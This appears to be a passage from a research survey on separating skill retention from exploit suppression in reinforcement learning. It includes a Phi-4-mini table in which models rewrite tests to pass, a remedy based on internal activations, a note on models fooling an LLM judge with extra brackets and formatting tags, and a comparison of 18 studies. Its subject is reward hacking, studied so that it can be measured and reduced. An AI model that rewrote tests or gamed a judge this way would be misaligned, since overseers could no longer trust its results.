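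The experiment has no arm with EWC or another method designed to retain skills. The checker also rewarded correct formatting, so the two rewards differ in more than whether the policy can fool them. It's unclear from accuracy alone whether the larger model lost its mathematical ability or only stopped showing it. The researchers saw models produce excessive brackets and new formatting tags to fool the judge, which could make even a correct answer hard to recognize.

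Wu and Tang measured skill and exploitation separately, with and without an available exploit. Their remedy reduces the reward for a response when the model's internal activations resemble those for sentences about taking shortcuts. The results for Phi-4-mini were:

| Could rewrite tests during training | Remedy | Exploit rate | Problems solved without access to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
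| No | Yes | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| Yes | No | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 24.9% | 12.0% |

The remedy made almost no difference when there was nothing to exploit, so its large benefit in the last row is unlikely to come from generally better skill retention. The same reasoning would apply to a KL penalty, but Wu and Tang kept its coefficient at 0.001 throughout, and exploitation was still almost complete at that strength.

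### How the main studies measure up

The next table applies these requirements to 18 of the studies discussed so far. A study counts as measuring exploitation if it tracked an identifiable exploit or measured how far the proxy reward diverged from the true reward. The last column gives each study's main limitation for separating retention from exploit suppression.

| Study | Reference policy learned from | Measured exploitation? | Exploit without the penalty? | Main limitation |
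|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Human play | No, only rewarded items | None reported | Very unequal skill |
| Scheller and colleagues | Human play | No, only task reward | None reported | Reference changed during training |
| Hafner and colleagues | Human play | No, though they tested real play | Not tested | No run without the penalty |
| Vinyals and colleagues | Human play | No, the reward was for winning | None reported | Unequal skill |
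| Jacob and colleagues | Human play | No, only strength and move prediction | None reported | No flawed reward |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Human driving | No, mainly collisions and realism | Disputed | True reward unknown |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | A bot or earlier training | No, only skills and progress | None reported | No planted exploit |
| *The Choice of Divergence* | Language-model training | No, only correct answers | None reported | No flawed reward |
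| Cornelisse and colleagues | Human driving | Yes, hurrying | Yes, but mild | No large exploit |
| Carey | Human play | Yes | Yes | No KL penalty |
| *Auto MC-Reward* | A scripted player | Yes | Not tested | No run without the penalty |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Mostly software; one language model | Yes | Yes | Coefficient chosen by true reward |
| Opryshko and colleagues | Training in a safe version | Yes | Yes | No agent trained with the penalty |
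| Gao and colleagues | Language-model training | Yes | Yes | No separate retention method |
| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* | Language-model training | Yes | Yes | Penalties may have been too weak |
| Cohen and colleagues | Language-model training | Yes | Not compared | No separate retention method |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Language-model training | Yes | Yes | No separate retention method |
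| *Wrong the Same Way* | Planted right and wrong answers | Yes | In some conditions | Very artificial task |

Ten of the 18 studies measured exploitation. Only two of those ten, Carey's and the 2026 driving study, used policies cloned from recorded human play or driving. Counting human writing as demonstrations would add five language-model studies, but the narrower count is the relevant one for agents like VPT's, which learn from people acting in an environment.

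Neither study settles the question for such agents. Carey's study had no KL penalty. The driving study is unusually free of the competence confound because its agents had no pretrained skills to lose. But its only clear exploit was hurrying, which earns much less reward than the exploits designers worry about most.

Ghost crafting would be a natural test for an agent pretrained on human play. The faithful reward would count an item only when Minecraft registers it as crafted, and the gameable reward would count it whenever it appears in the inventory. The difference between the two counts would give the exploit rate. Ghost crafting earns less reward than proper play, so EWC might suppress it as well as a KL penalty does. The researchers would therefore also need an exploit that earns more than proper play, such as repeatedly picking up the same pickaxe.
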